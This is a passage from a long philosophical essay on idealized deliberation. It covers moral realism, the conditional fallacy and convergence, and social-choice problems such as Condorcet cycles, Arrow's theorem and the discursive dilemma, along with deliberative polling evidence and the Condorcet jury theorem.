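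Sobel compares this to testing which ice cream somebody likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours, keep her equally hungry for each one and vary the order. They can do this without knowing which flavour she is tasting, so they are not rigging the test to get an answer they already believe. The precautions give her an accurate impression of what each flavour is like for her, but which one is her favourite still depends on how much she likes it.

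Enoch also argued that philosophers who base a person's good on her desires should start from her actual desires, since the attraction of their approach was that it connected her good to her as she is. Sobel finds this unconvincing, because visitors who ask local people which restaurants are good don't regard the desires they form after hearing the answer as somebody else's.

Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel seems to have explained why information matters to an individual's good, which is the case he set out to defend. But an ideal deliberation requires more than information. If thirty children at a party have to share one tub of ice cream, careful tasting will show which flavour each child prefers, but not why the loudest child shouldn't shout the others down or why the majority should give way to a child with a nut allergy.

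Ben-Moshe draws a reason for idealising that also covers fairness from Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. In Smith's account, people learn to judge themselves by imagining how an impartial spectator would see them. They begin by treating the approval of the people around them as the measure of proper conduct. Then they notice that some of these people are ignorant or have something to gain, so they imagine a spectator who is well informed and has nothing to gain. Ben-Moshe argues that since approval made conduct proper in the first place, it is reasonable to think the imagined spectator's approval does so too.

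Ben-Moshe's account is weakest where it corrects for partiality. In a later stage of his drawing example, the boy wants a judge with no personal stake, who can better assess the drawing's merits. That sounds as if the drawing has merits that his mother's affection makes her miss. If so, the impartial judge only indicates those merits, as Enoch's watch indicates the time. Ben-Moshe acknowledges that he has not ruled out this realist reading. Lillehammer, in *Analytical Dispositionalism and Practical Reason*, raises a similar question about who determines which conditions are favourable. If people's responses don't determine this, the theory contains at least one standard that is independent of those responses, though it was supposed to have none.

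### When becoming ideal changes the answer

In its simplest form, the constitutive claim about a person's good is that what is good for her is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. Suppose a woman has an hour to find the station in an unfamiliar town, and a shop is selling maps for $5. If she were fully informed, she would know every street and would not want a map. On this view, buying the map isn't good for her, even though she will probably miss her train without it.

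Philosophers call this the conditional fallacy. It is the mistake of defining something by what would happen under a certain condition, without noticing that the condition would change the thing itself. It occurs outside ethics too. If we define a live wire as one that would conduct electricity when touched, then a dead wire counts as live if it is attached to a device that switches on the current whenever anything touches the wire. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* cites several philosophers, including C. B. Martin in 1994, who have raised counterexamples to definitions of this form.

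Railton repairs the definition by treating the informed self as an adviser and asking what it would want for the actual person. The woman's informed self knows where the station is, but also knows that the actual woman doesn't, and so wants her to buy the map. This doesn't answer Sobel's objection that an adviser who has lived many lives can no longer find out what a sheltered life is like.

The same fallacy is easy to commit with a whole electorate. Suppose the council in the county with ten contaminated wells proposes to spend $20,000 on testing and warning signs. Fully informed voters would already know which wells to avoid, so if they voted only for themselves they would reject the signs. If none of them ever lied, they might also abolish the laws against fraud. The imagined voters therefore need to decide what the actual public, with its ignorance and dishonesty, should do. They would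 then probably pay for the signs. They also have to care about the actual public, since they have no use for the signs themselves.

### Agents who would endorse cruelty

None of these repairs helps if a person's considered attitudes are horrible. Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses an "ideally coherent Caligula" whose fundamental aim is to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs and makes no mistakes in reasoning. His desires fit together perfectly, and further reflection would not change them.

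Caligula is perhaps not a serious problem for an account of a person's own good, because something can be good for him and still be wrong. He is a greater problem for theories about what people have reason to do. Street holds that a person's reasons depend on what follows from their own values, and she accepts that Caligula would have most reason to torture people. Everybody else would still have reasons of their own to lock him up.

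Michael Smith cannot accept a fully rational Caligula so easily, because his theory requires every fully rational person to converge on the same desires. Even one possible Caligula would leave everyone, including Caligula's victims, without reasons of the kind Smith described. Firth's requirement of impartiality doesn't exclude Caligula, because someone who enjoys suffering regardless of whose it is shows no favouritism. Firth could exclude Caligula for not being otherwise normal, but then what is right would depend partly on what is normal among human beings.

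Some philosophers deny that there could be such a person. In *Moral Reason*, Julia Markovits argues that immoral action is necessarily inconsistent, which Sobel (2016) disputes in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?* Markovits argues, roughly, that anyone who takes his own aims to be worth pursuing must regard himself as valuable, and that whatever makes him valuable is equally true of other people. This would be a problem for a Caligula who thought his aims mattered because he mattered. But he might simply want people to suffer and make no claim about his own importance, and then it is hard to find the contradiction.

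A community deliberating under ideal conditions could still endorse cruelty, even though its members have to live with one another. Imagine 1,000 Caligulas in such a community. Each would prefer not to be tortured, so they might agree to leave each other alone. Suppose they also hold ten prisoners. The vote to torture the prisoners would be 1,000 to nil, or 1,000 to ten if the prisoners took part. Under majority rule, the constitutive claim implies that torturing them is right. Under a unanimity rule, the prisoners can block the torture but the Caligulas can block their release, so neither policy passes. A requirement that everyone affected must be able to accept the policy would protect the prisoners from torture, but the Caligulas could understand that requirement perfectly and still reject it.

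Ben-Moshe discusses the real cases that make this worrying, such as whole societies of slaveholders or Nazis. He points out that even a Nazi thinks he should be impartial when the interests of two Nazis conflict. The Nazi must then be stopped from arbitrarily limiting this impartiality to Nazis, and Ben-Moshe thinks that better information and sympathy with the victims can do this. His example is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. People told Newton that African parents commonly sold their children, but he had lived among Africans and had never heard of a case. He had often slept in their towns in a house full of goods with only a mat for a door.

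Newton was surrounded by false beliefs he could reject, and he was capable of sympathy. Caligula has no such false beliefs to reject, and he lacks the right kind of sympathy, since he imagines his victim's pain accurately and enjoys it. Ben-Moshe's answer may therefore apply to most actual slaveholders but not to the imagined community. Defenders who only want an account of human values may be satisfied with that. They can also use Arbital's fixed standard to say that the Caligulas act wrongly by the standard we mean. Anyone who thinks the Caligulas would be making a mistake, rather than merely having different values from ours, needs a standard that does not come from anyone's attitudes.

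### What a moral realist can keep

A moral realist believes there are such standards. For her, a community of Caligulas is wrong even if its members all agree, and giving them better information may not correct them. She has to reject the constitutive claim but can accept the evidential one, and Enoch's watch analogy gives her a straightforward reason to idealise.

How much the verdict should change her view depends on how likely the deliberators would be to reach it if it were wrong. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that moving the research money is right. She also thinks ideal deliberators would be 80% likely to favour moving it if that is right, and 40% likely if it is wrong. On learning that they would favour it, she should raise her 50% to about 67%. If they would be 80% likely to favour it either way, she would learn nothing from the verdict about whether it is right. Adding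 another million deliberators with the same prejudice would not change this.

The evidence is strongest where people disagree because some have made a mistake that information would correct, like the voter who confused policies A and B. It is weaker where they agree on the facts but weigh them differently. Newton's change of mind suggests that knowledge and sympathy can improve moral judgement too, although Ben-Moshe notes that his conversion to Christianity may explain part of it. The change also counts as an improvement only because most people are now confident that slavery is wrong. A realist has to check the deliberators against moral judgements she already trusts, whereas she could check a watch against another clock.

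Street challenged that trust in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), arguing that natural selection influenced people's basic values because those values helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, not because they were true. If so, more information might only give people a consistent version of the wrong values. Enoch, a realist, has replied that survival is at least somewhat good, so evolution would have pushed people towards some true beliefs about value. This gives realists some grounds for trusting their starting point, provided they accept that survival is good.

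Like the health minister who reopened her budget, the realist can examine the deliberators' reasons for herself. Once she has, their vote for the change gives her little further reason to support it.

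## Would people agree after ideal deliberation, and what if they did not?

The idea of a single ideal verdict is simplest if all the deliberators would agree. According to the convergence hypothesis, they would agree once they knew the facts, reasoned well and had talked for as long as they needed. Michael Smith's theory of right action depends on such a hypothesis, and so does any proposal that leaves out a decision rule.

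In 1986 the social theorist Jon Elster described a political version of the hypothesis that people would agree after ideal deliberation. Nobody would have to count votes, because "a rational discussion would tend to produce unanimous preferences". In *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (2017), the philosopher Christian List replies that very few real organisations manage to decide by consensus, and that the Quakers are the usual example of one that does. But real organisations have less time and information than ideal deliberators would, so their failure to agree does not refute the hypothesis.

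### Which disagreements would disappear

The Bloomfield Track is a road through World Heritage rainforest in the far north of Australia, and people disagree about whether to close it. In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, the political theorists Dryzek and Niemeyer sort them into three groups. Pragmatists care most about the local community and want to keep the road because they think it helps the community. Preservationists care most about the rainforest and want to close the road because they think it harms the forest. Optimists also care most about the rainforest, but they want to keep the road because they think tourism will make more people concerned about the forest.

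Suppose everybody learns that the road does serious damage and that tourism doesn't make up for it. The Optimists should change sides, since only a false belief separated them from the Preservationists. But the Pragmatists can accept the evidence about the damage and still think that an isolated community's access matters more.

A citizens' jury of twelve considered five options for a road, from sealing it with bitumen to closing it. Before the discussion, no option was the first choice of more than four jurors. Afterwards, seven favoured closure, partly because the discussion had made them doubt that the road did much for the community. The other five still disagreed. Another month of discussion might have changed their minds, or they might have cared about different things.

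Learning can also break up an agreement. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) compared people's rankings of options before and after nine deliberative polls on thirteen issues. They measured agreement, in effect, as the chance that two random participants had the same first choice. That chance rose on only four issues.

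Before a weekend of discussion in one poll about electricity in Texas, 103 of the 149 people who gave a first choice wanted new wind or solar plants. Afterwards, 115 of 224 chose conservation, 65 chose wind or solar, and 44 chose something else. The chance that two randomly chosen participants had the same first choice fell from 52% to 37%. Perhaps many of them had liked wind and solar power without thinking much about the alternatives. A weekend of discussion falls far short of ideal deliberation, so this result doesn't refute the claim that ideal deliberation would lead people to agree, but it is evidence against assuming that opinions steadily converge as people learn more.

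Defenders and critics of the hypothesis disagree about whether differences in basic values result from mistakes. A Pragmatist who puts the community first because he has never understood what the forest is like might change his mind if he had better information. But if he already understands it perfectly well, it is hard to see what the other deliberators could tell him. The imagined Caligula, whose desires survive any amount of reflection, is an extreme example of this second case. Most human disagreements are milder, and nobody knows how many of them would survive ideal deliberation.

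### How one procedure can have several endpoints

Even when people are willing to change their minds, there may be no single outcome that their deliberation would reach. Suppose Ana thinks 20% of a medical research budget should go to the diseases of the poor, Ben thinks 40% and Carla thinks 60%. They agree on all the facts. Each takes arguments seriously only from someone whose figure is within 20 percentage points of their own, and when two people persuade each other, both move to the midpoint between their figures.

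The order of the conversations changes the verdict by 20 percentage points. If Ana and Ben talk first, they both move to 30%. Carla's view is then too far from theirs for them to persuade her, so 30% wins by two to one. If Ben and Carla talk first, they both move to 50%, Ana's view is too far from theirs, and 50% wins instead.

List describes a formal model by the economists Juan Perote-Peña and Ashley Piggins that makes a similar assumption. In their model, the options have a correct ranking, and anyone who is right about a pair of options never gives that view up. The group is then sure to reach the right decision only if people are willing enough to listen to those who disagree with them, and if somebody has carefully designed who talks to whom, in what order, and how they vote. On the constitutive claim, no correct ranking exists before the deliberation, so nobody could design the process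 to reach it.

A defender could reasonably say that ideal deliberators would not ignore a person for being 30 points away. The order of conversations then no longer matters in the example, because if all three keep meeting in pairs and splitting the difference, they approach 40% whoever talks first. But 40% is just the average of their starting views. If Carla had started at 90%, they would have approached 50% without anybody learning more about malaria. The verdict then depends on the opinions people happened to start with, including any they picked up from a newspaper whose owner had an interest in the matter.

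Starting views matter in real discussions too. Discussion can make a mildly conservative group strongly conservative and a mildly progressive group strongly progressive, an effect called group polarisation. The same citizens could therefore end up further apart if they deliberated in like-minded groups than in mixed ones. List notes that researchers have found this mostly in like-minded groups, and that even there it seems not to occur when conditions are good enough. Better conditions may therefore remove polarisation, but if deliberators compromise, the result would still depend on where they began.

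### Why the decision rule becomes part of the answer

The jury's seven votes to five would close the road under majority rule but not under a two-thirds rule, as with the earlier vote on policies A and B. There is a good argument for majority rule when there are only two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that gives a result for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively to changes in the votes. Treating all voters alike is less obviously fair when some have much more at stake, as the owners of the shallow wells did in the town's vote on pumping.

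When there are three options, even people who accept majority rule have to say more about what they mean by it. Suppose 100 citizens have finished an ideal deliberation about whether to spend most of a research budget on cancer, most of it on parasites, or half on each.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Cancer | Even split | Parasites |
| 35 | Parasites | Even split | Cancer |
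| 25 | Even split | Parasites | Cancer |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the money goes to cancer. In a run-off between the top two, the 25 supporters of an even split switch to parasites, which wins by 60 to 40. If each option faces each of the others in turn, the even split wins, beating cancer by 60 to 40 and parasites by 65 to 35. The three rules produce different winners even though no voter in the example has made a mistake. Real elections use the first two rules, and many theorists favour the third.

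The citizens could vote on which rule to use, but they would need a rule for that vote too. A philosopher could write the rule into the description of the ideal deliberation, but then she would be choosing the research budget.

### Condorcet's cycle

A Condorcet winner is an option that at least ties with every other option in a head-to-head vote. The even split is the Condorcet winner in the example above. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about voting in 1785. He found that there may not be such an option, so defining the ideal verdict as the Condorcet winner may yield no verdict, though the definition may seem natural.

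Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla now have to choose one disease to fund, and these are their rankings after ideal deliberation:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Cancer | Malaria | Dementia |
| Ben | Malaria | Dementia | Cancer |
| Carla | Dementia | Cancer | Malaria |

Ana and Carla vote for cancer over malaria, Ana and Ben for malaria over dementia, and Ben and Carla for dementia over cancer. Each vote is two to one, so whichever disease they fund, two of the three voters would rather fund a different one.

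A chairman could get any result he liked by choosing the order of the votes. If the first vote is between cancer and malaria, and the second is between the winner and dementia, dementia wins. Cancer or malaria would win instead if it were the one left until the second vote. More information would not help, because the three voters' rankings already reflect everything they would learn.

Requiring a larger majority to replace one option with another doesn't always help either. Ingham (2013) points out that if there are at least as many options as people, then whichever option the group picks, there may be another that everyone but one person prefers.

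### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed, while he was still a graduate student, that the trouble isn't peculiar to head-to-head voting. He considered any procedure that starts from each person's ranking of the options, with ties allowed, and produces a ranking for the group. He asked whether such a procedure could meet five conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
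- It always ranks the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never produces a cycle.
- If everybody strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- There is no one person whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever everybody else prefers.

According to Arrow's theorem, no procedure meets all five conditions when there are more than two options (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014).

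The fourth condition is the least obvious. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each give two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Each disease then gets three points. Now suppose Ana moves malaria below dementia. Dementia gets four points, cancer three and malaria two. The group used to rank cancer and dementia equally and now ranks dementia higher, which the fourth condition forbids because nobody has changed their mind about which of those two is better.

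Dropping this condition may do less harm in an ideal deliberation than in a real election. One reason for wanting it is that people can otherwise gain by misreporting their rankings, but ideal deliberators would presumably be honest. Several scoring systems would then be available, however, and they can rank the same options differently. Another approach is to let people report how strongly they prefer one option to another. Arrow rejected this because he thought it made no sense to add one person's strength of feeling to another's. Deliberators who could vividly imagine each other's lives might be better placed to make such comparisons, but they would still have to agree on how to make them.

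Arrow's conditions don't depend on what people know, so his theorem applies to perfectly informed people as much as to ignorant ones. Ideal deliberation can avoid the theorem only by ruling out some combinations of rankings, so that the procedure no longer has to work for every possible combination.

List proved a related theorem about the discussion itself. He asked for a process that can start from any rankings, leaves everyone with a coherent ranking, preserves any unanimous agreement and doesn't make people always ignore their own starting views. He also required that people's final ranking of two options depend only on how everyone initially ranked those two. With more than two options, the only process that meets all these requirements is one in which nobody changes their mind. List thinks the last requirement is probably too strict, because what people learn about one option can reasonably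 affect how they compare two others. Adachi, Chung and Kurihara (2023) reach another impossibility result in *(The Impossibility of) Deliberation-Consistent Social Choice*, and conclude that every way of relaxing its axioms compromises some core value of democracy.

### The discursive dilemma

Another problem can arise when a group's members give reasons for a yes-or-no decision, even if they don't rank options. Let *p* be the statement that a child's death matters equally wherever the child lives, and *q* the statement that most of the research budget should go to the diseases of the poor.

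Ana accepts *p*, accepts that *q* follows from it, and so accepts *q*. Ben accepts *p*, but he thinks taxpayers are entitled to research on the diseases they are likely to get, so he rejects both "if *p* then *q*" and *q*. Carla agrees that *q* would follow if *p* were true, but she thinks a government should put its own country's children first. So she rejects *p*, and because she sees no other reason to accept *q*, she rejects *q* too.

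| | *p* | If *p* then *q* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three people has consistent views, but one majority accepts the first premise, another accepts the second, and another rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The three need not disagree about any matter of fact, so correcting their factual beliefs won't help. Pointing out the group's inconsistency gives none of them a reason to change either, since each person's own views are consistent.

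Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, illustrates the problem with three employees who own their company and have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. Two think the danger is serious, and a different two think the protection would work, but only one believes both and so supports giving up the pay rise. Pettit supposes that they have already deliberated properly. They keep the pay rise if they vote on the conclusion directly, but give it up if a chairman takes a vote on each premise and derives the decision from the results.

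The first method can leave a group with inconsistent views, while the second can commit it to a policy that most of its members reject. Pettit prefers that groups be consistent where possible, but notes that a group could also restore consistency by keeping its answer to *q* and giving up one of the premises. This leaves two candidates for the ideal verdict on the research budget. Asking the three about *q* directly gives "no", while working out the answer from their views on the premises gives "yes".

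### When people agree on what they disagree about

William Riker, the political scientist who did most to publicise cycles as a problem for democracy, accepted that discussion could prevent them if it gave voters a common view of what they were choosing between. He had in mind single-peaked preferences, where the options can be arranged in one line so that each person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction.

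List, Luskin and colleagues give the example of coal, natural gas and wind power. Coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still. A person who cares most about cost may prefer coal, then gas, then wind, and one who cares most about the environment may rank them in the opposite order. Somebody in between may put gas first. But if everyone considers only the trade-off between cost and the environment, nobody should put gas last.

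The 100 citizens who were dividing their budget between cancer and parasites have single-peaked preferences, with the even split in the middle of the line. If they stand in order of their favourite options, the voters at the midpoint want the even split. In a vote between the even split and cancer, these voters and everyone on the parasite side of them choose the even split, which gives it a majority. It beats parasites in the same way, with the votes of everyone from the midpoint to the cancer end. When preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite option is always a Condorcet winner, as Duncan Black showed in 1948. The rankings that Ana, Ben and Carla gave to the three diseases are not single-peaked, because each disease is somebody's last choice, and single-peaked preferences never put the middle of three options last.

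List, Luskin and colleagues tested whether deliberation moves people towards single-peaked preferences. Six of their nine polls were about electricity in Texas. The others were about Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, and an airport and tax sharing in New Haven. In each poll, 132 to 343 people ranked three to five options before and after a weekend of discussion. For each set of rankings, the researchers found the ordering of the options along a line that made the most people's preferences single-peaked, and recorded what share of the sample those people made up.

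This share rose by about 10 percentage points on average. The increase was 14 points on the seven issues that had received little public attention and 12 on the three with moderate attention, but the share hardly changed on the three most prominent issues. The largest increase, from 52% to 80%, was on whether towns around New Haven should share their property-tax revenue. The options on that issue range naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing.

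Learning seems to have contributed. On the ten issues for which the researchers could measure knowledge, the share rose by 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and by 5 among those who knew less, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. New Haven offers better evidence that discussion caused the increase on tax sharing. Half the participants there discussed the airport first and half discussed tax sharing first, and in each half the increase on tax sharing came largely or entirely around the time they discussed it.

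Many participants' rankings still did not fit a common line after the weekend. On one Texas question about the goals of electricity policy, the best line fitted only 33% of participants. But all thirteen issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after deliberation, so deliberation had no cycle at the top to remove. It did change the winner on eight issues.

Cycles may be rare in any case. List explains that they are most likely when every possible ranking is equally common. If some rankings are even slightly more common than others in a suitable way, the chance of a cycle approaches zero as the number of voters grows. There are exceptions, but he thinks they are more contrived. The economist Amartya Sen showed that a weaker condition than single-peakedness is also enough to prevent cycles: among any three options, there is one that nobody puts first, one that nobody puts second or one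 that nobody puts last.

Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, argue that the usual account of deliberation needs qualifying. In their computer simulations, rational deliberation tended to bring groups closer to single-plateaued preferences, where a person can have several equally good favourites that sit next to each other when the options are arranged in a line.

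These results make Condorcet's cycle a less serious practical problem than it first appears. They do not show which decision rule is correct, since cancer still has the most first choices among the 100 citizens even though their preferences are perfectly single-peaked. They also do not solve the discursive dilemma, because single-peakedness is a condition on how people rank options, and the dilemma concerns whether they accept logically connected statements.

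### Meta-consensus

Dryzek and Niemeyer use "meta-consensus" for agreement about what is at issue rather than on the answer. It can concern values, when each side accepts that the other's values are legitimate without agreeing which should come first. It can concern beliefs, when people accept that a belief they do not share is credible and relevant. It can also concern the options themselves. Agreement about the options can produce single-peaked preferences, and it can also reduce the number of options, as it did in the Bloomfield jury. The jurors came to think that leaving the road open in any form would lead to more development, so they saw the choice as one between closing it and leaving it open. This ruled out a cycle, because it reduced five options to two and a cycle needs at least three.

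Agreement of this limited kind is possible between people with very different values. In Colorado, between 60 and 70 people met to advise the state government on HIV and AIDS. They included gay activists, people with AIDS and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. The activists wanted to treat AIDS as a matter of public health, while the Christians saw it as entirely a moral issue. After a long series of meetings, each side realised that it would not change the other's values. They agreed in writing that prevention methods should suit communities with a range of moral views, and recommended both moral education in schools and sexually explicit material aimed at gay men. Each side still objected to one of these measures. The group then began to discuss whether being gay was a choice, and the mediator suggested that everyone go home before the discussion became a serious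 argument.

This is evidence against convergence on values, at least over a few months, but it also shows that people can agree on a policy without it. Each side could live with the policy, given what might happen otherwise. Ideal deliberation, without threats or unequal power, might have changed what each side would accept, so the same people might not have chosen the Colorado agreement under those conditions.

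People can also agree on what is at issue because somebody has misled them. Before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, monarchists and supporters of a directly elected president attacked the official proposal for a president appointed by parliament as a "politician's republic". Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest that this campaign explains why the rankings of 83% of participants in the deliberative poll fitted one line before deliberation began. During the weekend, participants moved from thinking about elitism to thinking about republic against monarchy, and the share whose rankings fitted the best line fell to 78%. The number of participants who ranked a president appointed by parliament first rose from 69 to 209. Well-ordered preferences are therefore not enough to show that people have deliberated well.

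Any meta-consensus also excludes some views. Dryzek and Niemeyer, for example, do not think it should extend to Nazi values or crackpot science. They suggest judging a meta-consensus partly by whether people reached it through free discussion of the kind Habermas proposed. That judgment then depends on the conditions of deliberation, and people disagree about what those should be.

### Does "the will of the people" name one thing?

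Under majority rule, Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen's definition of the will of the people usually gives a single answer to one question with two options. Weale argues in *The Will of the People* that when people face more than two simple alternatives, there is often no clear answer to what a majority favours.

The British referendum offered two options, but there was more than one way to leave the European Union. Suppose that, of 100 well-informed voters, 48 want to remain, 30 want to leave without a trade agreement and 22 want to leave but keep close ties. A majority of 52 want to leave, but remaining is the most common first choice. If leaving with close ties is the second choice of the other 78 voters, it beats remaining by 52 to 48 and leaving without an agreement by 70 to 30, although only 22 people put it first. Three politicians could each use these figures to claim that the informed public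 was on their side.

Weale adds that governments have to interpret referendum results, so appeals to the will of the people tend to strengthen the executive. In the example, a prime minister who had won 52 votes for "leave" could choose either version of leaving and say that the people had demanded it. Asking what better-informed voters would want doesn't remove this power unless somebody also specifies the options and the rule.

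Weale wants to abandon the idea of the will of the people, and Riker thought that democracy, understood as government by that will, was incoherent. The political scientist Gerry Mackie notes that far from all social choice theorists accept Riker's interpretation. The deliberative polls also give some reason to doubt it, because each of the thirteen issues had an option that no other could beat in a head-to-head vote. The participants' considered will was therefore reasonably definite once the list of options was fixed.

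An ideal verdict can also rule out some options without choosing between the rest. If Ana, Ben and Carla would all rather fund work on any of the three diseases than build the ministry a new headquarters, they have a clear collective view against the headquarters, even though their majority preferences among cancer, malaria and dementia still form a cycle.

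## Can ideal deliberation settle technical questions of fact?

People who rank cancer, malaria and dementia differently may all be reasonable, but some questions have an answer that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Say a county needs to know whether an old road bridge will carry a 40-tonne lorry. The residents could study the drawings, discuss them on fair terms for a month and agree unanimously that it will, and the bridge might still collapse under the lorry.

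This is an old worry about democracy. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, repeats the ancient comparison with medicine, where most people do not know enough to make a life-or-death decision and it would be stupid to hold a vote on one. Idealised deliberation looks like an answer to this, because its participants know more than real voters do. The difficulty returns when we ask what they know about the bridge:

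1. Whether the bridge will carry the lorry depends on its steel and its foundations, and not on anybody's opinion.
2. The description of the ideal deliberation either stipulates that the participants know whether the bridge will carry the lorry, or it does not.
3. If it does, somebody has put the answer in at the start, and the verdict only repeats it.
4. If it does not, the participants can reason faultlessly from everything they know, agree with each other and be wrong.
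5. So in neither case does the verdict make the answer right.

Imagining an ideal deliberation does not help an engineer find out whether a bridge is safe. The deliberators would get the answer right if the thought experiment stipulates that they are fully informed. But to work out what they would say, the engineer would first have to find out whether the bridge is safe.

If she gives the deliberators only the evidence that exists today, the fourth premise applies. A weld may have a crack that no inspection has found, so the deliberators could have all the existing evidence, make no mistakes, and still approve the bridge.

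The constitutive claim is therefore false for technical questions. Most of its defenders can accept this, because they meant it to cover only values. Firth's ideal observer, for example, knows every non-ethical fact before reacting to anything.

### Habermas on truth and rightness

Someone could reject the first premise by defining truth as whatever people would agree on after an ideal discussion. Habermas seems to have held a view like this in the early 1970s. According to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on him, he wrote that the truth condition of a statement is the potential assent of everybody else. He soon saw difficulties with the theory and never allowed his main essay on it to appear in English.

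One difficulty is that a claim can be false despite having the best justification anyone could give, or true without anyone being able to justify it. For example, if no record survives of whether it rained on a certain field in Kent on the morning of 3 March 1200, people could discuss the question for ever under perfect conditions without having grounds to agree, even though it has a correct answer.

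Habermas later separated factual claims from moral ones. In *Truth and Justification*, a collection that includes the chapter "Rightness versus Truth", he holds that the objective world, rather than agreement, makes a statement true. He continued to define moral rightness by ideal agreement, and held that there is nothing further in the world for a valid norm to match.

He still called rightness analogous to truth, and the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that he never explained the basis of the analogy. Stojanov, a philosopher of education, interprets it as meaning that true statements and right norms both hold beyond the particular discussion in which people justified them. For norms, this is because there may always be more people whose interests the discussion has to include. On this reading, the town that voted to pump groundwater could be wrong about what is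 right because it left out the village down the valley. But its belief that the wells refill in winter would be wrong only if they don't refill.

Even on Habermas's later view, rightness depends partly on facts, because his test concerns the foreseeable consequences of a norm. If townspeople agree to pump groundwater because they wrongly believe that their wells will refill, they have accepted consequences that will not happen. Without a hydrologist's measurements, their agreement is weak evidence of what is right.

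### How often would a majority be right?

The verdict of an ideal deliberation might be good evidence about whether a bridge is safe, even though it can't make the bridge safe. Condorcet produced the best-known argument for trusting large groups on questions of fact.

His jury theorem concerns a majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct independently of the vote. It assumes that every voter has the same chance *a* of being right, that *a* is greater than one half, and that the voters are independent, so that learning that one of them is right tells you nothing about whether another is. For an odd number of voters *n*, the chance that the majority is right is

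*M* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *a*ᵏ × (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. Each term is the chance that exactly *k* voters are right.

If three voters are each right 60% of the time, the probability that all three are right is 0.6³, or 0.216. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, which adds 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than a single voter. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, less often than a single voter. Both effects are stronger in larger groups.

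| Voters | Majority right if *a* = 0.6 | Majority right if *a* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| 101 | about 98% | about 2% |

As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% in the first case and zero in the second.

Estlund points out that tossing a coin is perfectly fair, so people who would rather hold a vote presumably expect voters to be right more often than the coin, which would be right half the time. On technical questions, voters may not do better than that. If 60% of them misunderstand the 5% error rate of the well test described earlier, a bigger electorate makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Ideal conditions help here, because people who reason well don't make that mistake.

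Independence is harder to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains why having people vote in secret without consulting each other isn't enough. Voters who have never met may have read the same witness report or learned the same method of analysis, and a hot, noisy room can impair everyone's judgement at once. When one voter is wrong for such a reason, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

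Suppose all 101 voters rely on one survey of the bridge. The survey has an 80% chance of being sound, in which case each voter is right 70% of the time, and a 20% chance of being misleading, in which case each is right 20% of the time. Averaged over both cases, each voter is still right 60% of the time. But the majority is almost always right when the survey is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so it is right about 80% of the time instead of 98%. Adding a million voters who had read the same survey would not raise this figure.

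Condorcet's theorem is an awkward argument for idealised deliberation. In an ideal discussion everybody shares what they know, so they all end up relying on the same evidence. Three people might each have one independent clue that is right 60% of the time. If they pool their clues and all follow what most of the clues indicate, they will be right 64.8% of the time, the same as if they had voted without any discussion.

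Discussion has an advantage when some people know more than others. Suppose one of the three is an engineer who is right 90% of the time, while the other two are right 60% of the time. If they vote separately, the majority is right 79.2% of the time, because the other two sometimes outvote her when she is right. If they talk first, recognise that she knows much more and follow her, they are right 90% of the time. On technical questions, a good discussion may mostly be a way of finding out whom to believe. For related reasons, Keren thinks that a consensus of scientists may be a better guide to some questions than an informed public.

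Even people who share all their evidence and reason perfectly can be wrong, because all the evidence there is may be misleading or inconclusive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that even very large groups are normally fallible for this reason, but defends the milder claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable than smaller ones under suitable assumptions.

A moral realist can also apply the theorem to values, but someone who makes the constitutive claim can't, because on her view there is no independent answer that each voter could have a 60% chance of getting right.

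### What discussion cannot supply

Discussion can help engineers decide what to measure when they test a bridge, but they still have to load it and measure how far it sags. Similarly, a hydrologist might learn only from residents that the council moved the river gauge in 1970, or that a mark on the church wall shows a flood from before anyone kept records. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry similarly criticises Habermas for sharply separating discussion from action, since scientists test claims by combining arguments with observations and experiments.

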